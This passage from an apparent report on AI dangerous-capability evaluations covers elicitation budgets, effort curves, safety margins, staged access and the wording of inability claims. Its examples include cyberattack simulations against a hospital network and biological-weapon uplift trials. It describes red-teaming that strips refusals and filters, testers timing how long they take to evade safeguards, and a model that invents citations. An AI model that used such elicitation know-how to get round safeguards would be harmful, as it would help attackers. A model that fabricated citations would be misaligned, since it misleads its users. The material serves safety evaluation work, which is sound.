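The most encouraging recent evidence concerns cyberattacks. In an earlier RAND trial, people using 2025 language models showed no statistically significant uplift and almost never solved the harder challenges. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the agents available in April 2026 make hacking much more accessible, even to people without special expertise. The models had also improved by then, so we can't tell from this comparison how much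 of the change came from letting agents do the work. But an evaluator who tested only people using a chatbot would now miss much of what attackers could do with agents.

Agents are less reliable when the work requires judgement. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They reported that the agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than people. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones. The researchers were studying an incident rather than trying to elicit a skill from a model, but evaluators need the same kind of judgement to decide why an attempt failed.

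Evaluators should first automate the tests whose success a computer can verify, such as stealing a password or writing a working exploit. In biology, a qualified person still has to read the protocols. Agents that run on the same model may also miss the same attacks, so ten thousand attempts could contain only a handful of different ideas.

### Better aim

Evaluators can spend more hours on each route without new resources by testing fewer routes. In the earlier example, ten testers divided 1,200 hours among twenty routes and had 60 for each. If they test only five routes, they have 240 hours for each, but the developer has no evidence about the other fifteen. A compromise is to screen all twenty for ten hours each, which uses 200 hours and leaves another 200 for each of the five most worrying routes. Testers can still miss a dangerous route if it looks harmless after ten hours.

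Concentrated work on a single test can change its results a great deal. Earlier researchers had reported that the model GPT-4o solved up to 40% of the hacking challenges in InterCode-CTF. Petrov and Volkov report that a later team raised this to 92% in five weeks, which is longer than most evaluators get for all their testing.

Evaluators can also aim their effort better by choosing tests that resemble the attacker's work. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Question sets are cheap to run and make models easy to compare, but they are a poor test of how much a model would help an attacker who already knows the answers and needs help with planning. Some of that effort would do more good in long tasks with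 specialists.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) offers a usable standard for recruiting those specialists. Testers should on average be more competent than the attackers they represent, and should have comparable resources and a real incentive to succeed. The attacker in the paper's example is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. It would be fairly easy to find testers who meet this standard for a novice, but finding testers to represent an expert-backed team would be expensive, and there may not be enough suitable people available at short notice.

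### Setting a safety margin

A safety margin should cover what an attacker could add to the evaluators' result, and an effort curve provides an estimate of that.

Suppose a model is considered dangerous if it can complete 25 steps of a simulated cyberattack. With $1,000 of computing, the model being tested completes 16 steps on average, and the evaluators found that each tenfold increase in spending adds four. The attacker profile allows $50,000, fifty times as much.

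Expected gain: 4 × log₁₀ 50 ≈ 6.8 steps

Level at which to act: 25 − 6.8 = 18.2 steps

At 16 steps, the model passes. But suppose the measurements are also consistent with six steps for each tenfold increase. The attacker's gain would then be 10.2 steps, the developer should act at 14.8, and the model would fail. If the evaluators can't settle the question with more measurements before release, the developer should use the lower level.

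Without a curve, the developer might choose a round number, such as 20% below the threshold, and act at 20 steps. A model that completed 19 would pass, and an attacker with $50,000 would take it to nearly 26. If the attacker had only $2,000 and gained about one step, the same rule would hold back models well short of danger. The developer can't tell from the 20% figure which mistake it is making, so the margin is a guess. For the same reason, readers can't tell whether GPT-6 Astra's 12% gap below the threshold on OpenAI's virus-shell test was enough.

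The margin must also allow for methods that others publish after the test. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues address a similar problem in evaluating safeguards. They plot how many harmful requests each tester gets answered against the time the tester spends evading the safeguards. They then extend the curves and require the estimated risk to stay acceptable for at least the next month, assuming the developer needs a month to respond. They call the month an arbitrary stand-in, and each developer should use its own response time.

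A developer can't repair an open-weight model after release, so the safety margin has to cover improvements in attackers' methods for as long as people use the model, and nobody can estimate those improvements well. Even for a closed model, one good idea can shift the whole curve, as Project Naptime's tools did for GPT-4 Turbo. Evaluators should therefore plot the curve with the best software they have, and test with a second kind of software before they rely on the curve.

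### Staged access

With staged access, the developer releases a model to vetted users first and keeps testing it before giving anyone else access. This delays most attackers while evaluators, and perhaps hundreds of experienced users, learn what the model can do. If they find something dangerous, the developer can still add safeguards or stop expanding access.

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest example. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and still had not released it to the general public at least four months later, when AI Futures Notes discussed the decision. AISI tested it in April and again a month later. In the second test, it completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which it had failed to do before. A general release in April would have come before anyone knew of that result.

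The developer loses revenue during the restricted stage, and outsiders may object to its choice of users. Vetted users also have little reason to look for ways to cause harm, so months of ordinary use can't replace deliberate testing. Attackers may try to get access before release. One of the criminals in Anthropic's misuse report attacked about 30 AI companies in search of an unreleased Claude model. The developer should decide before the first stage begins which results would stop it from moving to the next, because commercial pressure to expand will grow.

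Staged access can't help once the weights are public, because the developer can no longer limit the model to approved users or withdraw it if a later test goes badly. More testing would then only help warn potential victims. Before that point, the developer can offer the model through its own servers and publish the weights months later, or start with a smaller version, as OpenAI did over nine months with GPT-2 in 2019. Its only other option is to delay the release, as OpenAI did twice with its open-weight model in the summer of 2025, the second time for more safety tests, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*.

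### Three extra weeks or three times the money

Suppose a team has four working days with a model and would take 20 days on average to find a dangerous capability, at a constant rate. Its chance of finding the capability in time is 18%. Three extra weeks would give it 19 working days and raise the chance to 61%. Three times the money might at best pay for three teams of the same quality over four days, which would raise the chance to 45%. Extra time is therefore worth more than extra money when people have to think, wait for results or change their approach, though money can be worth more when agents do the work in parallel.

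Only the developer can grant staged access or a waiting period. An evaluator with any influence should ask for staged access first, because it could add months. The remaining options rank as follows for an evaluator with three extra weeks and no extra money:

1. Better aim. The evaluators should spend most of the time on the one or two routes where the developer's claim is weakest, because these weeks allow a kind of work that wasn't possible in four days.
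2. An effort curve and a margin based on it. These take a few days, and without them nobody can interpret a near miss.
3. Closer access to the developer's staff and tools. Two researchers achieved a lot this way in three weeks, but negotiating the terms could take just as long, so this is worthwhile only if an agreement already exists.
4. Automated elicitation, which can run overnight but will soon exhaust an unchanged computing budget.
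5. A bounty. Palisade's experience with recruitment suggests that three weeks is too short to find good entrants, let alone to vet them.

With three times the money and the same deadline, the order changes:

1. Specialists who match the attacker profile, especially in biology, where computing can't replace somebody who recognises a good protocol.
2. A second team with different software. Palisade's results varied more with the choice of agent than most evaluators would expect, and a second team is less likely to repeat the first team's mistakes.
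3. Automated elicitation. For cyberattacks this should come first, because computers can check the results. The money should go to new methods before it goes to repetition, since three times as many attempts would add only about two steps in the example above (4 × log₁₀ 3 ≈ 1.9).
4. Measurements at higher levels of effort, which make the safety margin more reliable. The evaluators should already have drawn a basic curve from their original budget.
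5. A bounty on the previous model. It is cheap and may produce better software, but probably too late for this release.

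## Deciding what an inability claim may say

After testing, the developer has to decide what its results allow it to claim, and the answer can change completely depending on which attacker it has in mind. Anthropic's 2026 judgements about biological weapons illustrate this well because the company published many of its tests, its reasons and its doubts.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and state programmes

In February, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had not reached the threshold of being able to substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. Zhang's summary, that the company could not confidently rule out such help, is a little stronger than what Anthropic wrote. But Anthropic did call the judgement "less clear" than it would like, and warned that ruling out the threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible" with current methods.

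The model scored too highly on the automated tests for them to still be useful, so Anthropic relied mainly on experts. In one trial, 20 molecular biologists with doctorates had up to 20 hours over three days to design novel biological workflows. Those with a model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet, but the graders did not broadly judge any plan highly creative or likely to succeed.

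In another trial, experts wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted the critical failures in it. An average below 1.8 failures out of 18 would have counted against the model. Anthropic had lowered this limit from the 4.5 used in earlier rounds after further analysis and expert advice, which made it easier for a model to pass as safe. People using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, so the model would have passed under either limit.

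Anthropic gave the participants a different number of days in each round:

| Model | Days allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.6 |

The failures fall as the days increase, and the newest model is in the middle. Anthropic acknowledged that the different time limits might explain some of the differences. Suppose they explain all of them. Doubling the time from two days to four then removes 2.8 failures, and at that rate people using Opus 4.6 would reach the limit of 1.8 after about ten days:

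Doublings needed: (6.6 − 1.8) ÷ 2.8 ≈ 1.7

Days needed: 3 × 2¹·⁷ ≈ 10

This estimate is crude, since it uses three results from three models, and some errors may survive any amount of desk work. But a state programme would have months or years, so a three-day trial is weak evidence about what such a programme could do. Anthropic admitted that it had a limited understanding of the attackers, partly because it lacked access to restricted information. It therefore could not describe the resources of the attacker named in its threshold with much confidence.

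### Mythos 5 and the reworded threshold

By June Anthropic was using two thresholds, CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers a single model released in two forms. Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos 5 lacks some of them and is open only to vetted partners. Anthropic took a different position on the model for each kind of attacker:

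| Attacker | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| People with basic technical training who want a known weapon | It treats the model as able to help them significantly, and relies on safeguards |
| Well-resourced expert teams developing a novel weapon | The model can probably speed up their work and materially raise their chance of success |
| Well-resourced teams that lack a world-leading specialist | The model can't replace most such specialists, though it may now do so in a few areas |
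| Highly capable states that make a determined attempt to get the model | They could have a significant chance of getting it without safeguards |

Only the third row, which corresponds to CB-2, contains an inability claim. So Anthropic could write that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" and still conclude that the model did not cross the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

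The strongest evidence against the claim came from an exercise in protecting rice from an engineered fungus. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours with Mythos 5. Three pairs included a specialist in plant disease. Two of the other three pairs produced better plans than any pair with a specialist. Graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Every pair had the model, so the exercise could not test that estimate, and six pairs are too few to establish that specialists no longer have an advantage.

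Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was poor at generating open-ended ideas and at strategic judgement. It mostly recombined published knowledge, favoured overcomplicated designs, and sometimes carried out plans after noticing flaws in them. In a separate trial, five three-person teams planned a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps.

Anthropic gave less weight to impressive results from short tests. It argued that AI tends to do worse in real work than on well-defined tasks, and that getting a model's best scientific work takes scientific expertise, skill with models and, often, repeated attempts. These are good reasons to expect less from a novice, but CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams, the attackers most likely to have the expertise and the time.

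One of Anthropic's tests suggests that more time would help attackers. Mythos 5 had to predict how RNA sequences would perform and design better ones. Anthropic then gave it eight scored reports from earlier attempts, a limit of 24 hours instead of two, and twice as many tokens. Its results improved on three of the four measures. Anthropic concluded that the model is more capable in long scientific tasks that let it build on early results, as a weapons team would.

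The wording of the threshold mattered as much as the evidence. CB-2 used to cover help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic changed it to cover models that could functionally replace world-leading specialists, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in ConductAtlas' database of companies' published terms. ConductAtlas found the change in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which came out less than two weeks before the Mythos 5 system card. In August, Anthropic reported that its models might give relevant attackers significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

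The new wording is easier to test because evaluators can compare teams with and without a specialist. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but on a plain reading, a model that can significantly uplift well-resourced attackers would have crossed the old threshold. The new threshold leaves out a team that already has its specialists and uses the model to work much faster. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi accepts that a model replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one.

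The verdict has stayed the same for later models. In July Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as past CB-1 but not CB-2, and it later gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections as Opus 5. In September it again concluded that its most capable model, now Mythos 5.1, fell short of CB-2. In an independent review of the public evidence, MCNAIR pointed out that this conclusion depends heavily on labour-intensive tests. Such tests are hard to repeat on a larger scale when a result is close.

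### Safeguards without proof of danger

A developer that can't show inability can stop claiming it, treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold, and rely on safeguards. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, according to a summary of the model's *System card*, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training. OpenAI made a similar decision about biology when it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and by the time of the release it had judged that the model had reached that level.

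Astra is a good argument for such precautionary designations. If OpenAI had waited for proof before tightening its controls, it would have spent the intervening weeks handling a Critical model with weaker ones. A developer also needs much less evidence to justify precaution than to justify an inability claim. If p is the probability that the model is past the threshold, L the loss that safeguards would prevent in that case, and c their cost, the safeguards are worthwhile when

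p × L > c.

If the loss the safeguards would prevent is more than 20 times their cost, the developer should add them even at a probability of 5%, so it doesn't have to settle whether the probability is 5% or 50%.

Fable 5's filters can hinder legitimate users. When they detect a sensitive topic in biology or cybersecurity, a weaker model answers instead or the request fails. Anthropic admitted at launch that the filters were stricter than ideal and sometimes blocked harmless requests. A vaccine researcher may therefore lose Fable 5's help because of a danger that nobody has demonstrated.

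In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic explained that when it already has the necessary safeguards, it may go into less detail about whether a model has crossed the threshold. This saves evaluators time, but outsiders learn less about what the model could do if the safeguards failed, which matters most if someone steals the weights. Developers can't take this kind of precaution with an open-weight release.

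A developer that treats one threshold as crossed, as a precaution, still has to claim that its model falls short of the next, as OpenAI does for Astra and the Critical level in biology. Anthropic took a middle course with Fable 5, adding filters for advanced biology while maintaining that the model had not crossed CB-2. This seems sensible when the judgement is close, because the public release no longer depends entirely on the inability claim being right.

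### A verdict worked from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to release a closed model and needs to know whether it could help someone shut down a hospital's computers. The evaluators have a 20-step attack on a simulated hospital network. At step 17, the model gains control of the backups. An attacker could finish from there with ordinary ransomware, so the developer treats reaching step 17 as dangerous.

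The effort record lists five testers, ten working days and about $30,000 of computing. The testers had a version of the model without refusals or filters but could not fine-tune it. They spent 400 hours in total on four routes. Half of that time went into agent software that helped on every route, and another 100 hours went into the hospital route.

Hours on the hospital route: 100 + 200 = 300

If shared hours count half: 100 + (200 ÷ 2) = 200

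The developer chooses two attackers. The typical one is an amateur who works for 160 hours over a month, has practised with a downloaded agent framework, and can spend $10,000 through a stolen company account. The worst plausible attacker is a criminal group of ten professionals with 6,800 hours and $1 million. The developer leaves out state attackers because it has no evidence about them.

The evaluators put in more hours than the amateur, but the criminals would put in 23 to 34 times as many hours as the evaluators. Even for the amateur, a run of failures that short rules out very little. The evaluators therefore also measured how far the model got at different levels of spending:

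| Cost of each run | Number of runs | Furthest step reached |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 20 | 7 |
| $100 | 20 | 9 |
| $100 | 100 | 9 |
| $1,000 | 20 | 11 |

More runs of the same length made no difference, but each tenfold increase in the cost of a run added two steps. The results vary enough that the true gain could be three steps. The evaluators' best agent software got two steps further than their basic version, so they allow another two steps for methods others might publish in the next six months.

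| | Amateur | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Furthest step in testing | 11 | 11 |
| Most expensive run the attacker could afford | $10,000 | $100,000, ten times |
| Gain from longer runs | 2 to 3 | 4 to 6 |
| Allowance for new methods | 2 | 2 |
| Estimated furthest step | 15 to 16 | 17 to 19 |

The amateur stays below step 17 in both cases, though by only one step in the worse case. The criminals reach step 17 even in the better case. The two columns use the same model and test results and differ only in the assumed attacker.

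Next, the developer considers what its evaluators had that attackers lack. Users of the released model would face refusals and filters, and a real hospital might notice the intrusion. These obstacles make it less likely that an amateur would get as far as step 15. The developer hasn't measured their effects, so it shouldn't subtract steps for them, but it can mention them as reasons to think the estimate is cautious. The obstacles are much less reassuring about the criminals, who have the time and skill to get around them.

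The developer can therefore make an inability claim about the amateur but not about the criminal group. It could pay for a few runs at $10,000 each to see whether progress slows. If the runs got no further than step 12, the estimate for the criminals would fall to step 15 at most. If they reached step 13 or 14, as the current curve predicts, the claim about the criminals would still fail, and the developer should treat the model as dangerous in the criminals' hands and rely on safeguards.

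### Three ways to word the result

The claim "The model cannot carry out a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital" would be unsupported. It doesn't specify the attacker, so it includes the criminal group, for which the evaluators' own estimate suggests the opposite. It also covers every hospital and every method of attack, although the evaluators tested one simulated network and spent fewer hours on the other methods.

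The evidence does support a longer version: "Without refusals or filters, the model got no further than step 11 of 20 in a simulated attack on an undefended hospital network, in runs costing up to $1,000. For the next six months, an amateur with 160 hours, $10,000 of computing and no ability to fine-tune the model is unlikely to get it past step 16. Step 17 would be dangerous. This claim does not cover organised criminals, states or other kinds of attack."

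This wording gives the attacker, the effort, the margin and a date after which the developer must test again. It could also be proved wrong, for example if an amateur with $5,000 shut down a hospital in this way two months later. The claim covers one amateur, so a developer that expects hundreds of amateurs should add that together they would try a wider range of methods than five testers did.

A third version is too weak to be useful: "Our tests found no evidence that the model can shut down a hospital, although no test can rule out every risk." This would be true even after a single afternoon of testing, so nobody could use it to choose between releasing the model, adding filters and testing for longer. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning whom Zhang quotes, told Canadian members of parliament that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".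 He is right about safety in general, but a developer can still make a narrower claim about a particular attacker, and should do so instead of making a statement that would fit any model.

The type of test limits the wording too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body, distinguishes three types:

- Comparing a new model with an older one can show that the new one is no more capable. This is enough only if the developer was right about the older model, or if the safeguards that made the older model safe will protect the new one as well.
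- Testing for a bottleneck, such as laboratory skill, can show that the model doesn't remove that obstacle. The conclusion depends on experts having correctly identified what stops attackers.
- A simulation of a large part of an attack doesn't need that assumption, but it has to be realistic and have enough participants to detect an effect.

The hospital test is a simulation, and its realism is limited mainly by its lack of defenders. If the evaluators had only asked the model questions about network security, the developer could not have written anything about how far an attacker would get.

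### Signs that a claim outruns its evidence

A reader who has only the published claim can look for these signs:

- The developer names no attacker. Anthropic avoided this with Claude Sonnet 5. It considered the model's help limited for people who otherwise couldn't develop chemical or biological weapons, and said it was uncertain how much the model might speed up people with existing expertise.
- Results appear without hours. For the five teams that planned a biological attack with Mythos 5, Anthropic gave the number of people and their backgrounds but not how long they had.
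- Performance was still rising when testing stopped. On one of Anthropic's tests of AI research, Opus 4.6 more than doubled its score with experimental agent software. A claim based only on the standard software would have been badly out of date before anyone published it.
- The developer uses a novice trial to dismiss experts. Anthropic recruited people with doctorates for its higher thresholds, which is the right approach even though its trials were short.
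- The threshold changed shortly before the verdict. There may be a good reason, but the developer should report whether the model would have passed under the old wording as well.
- Opinion has taken the place of measurement. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.6 and automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought that the model could fully replace a junior researcher. Even if they had been a random sample, up to 17% of the staff could have disagreed.
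- An attacker with time could fix the faults that explain the failures. Mythos 5 invented citations and lost track of constraints in long sessions, and Anthropic expects that better prompts and software could reduce both problems. A well-resourced team would probably make those improvements in its first few weeks.
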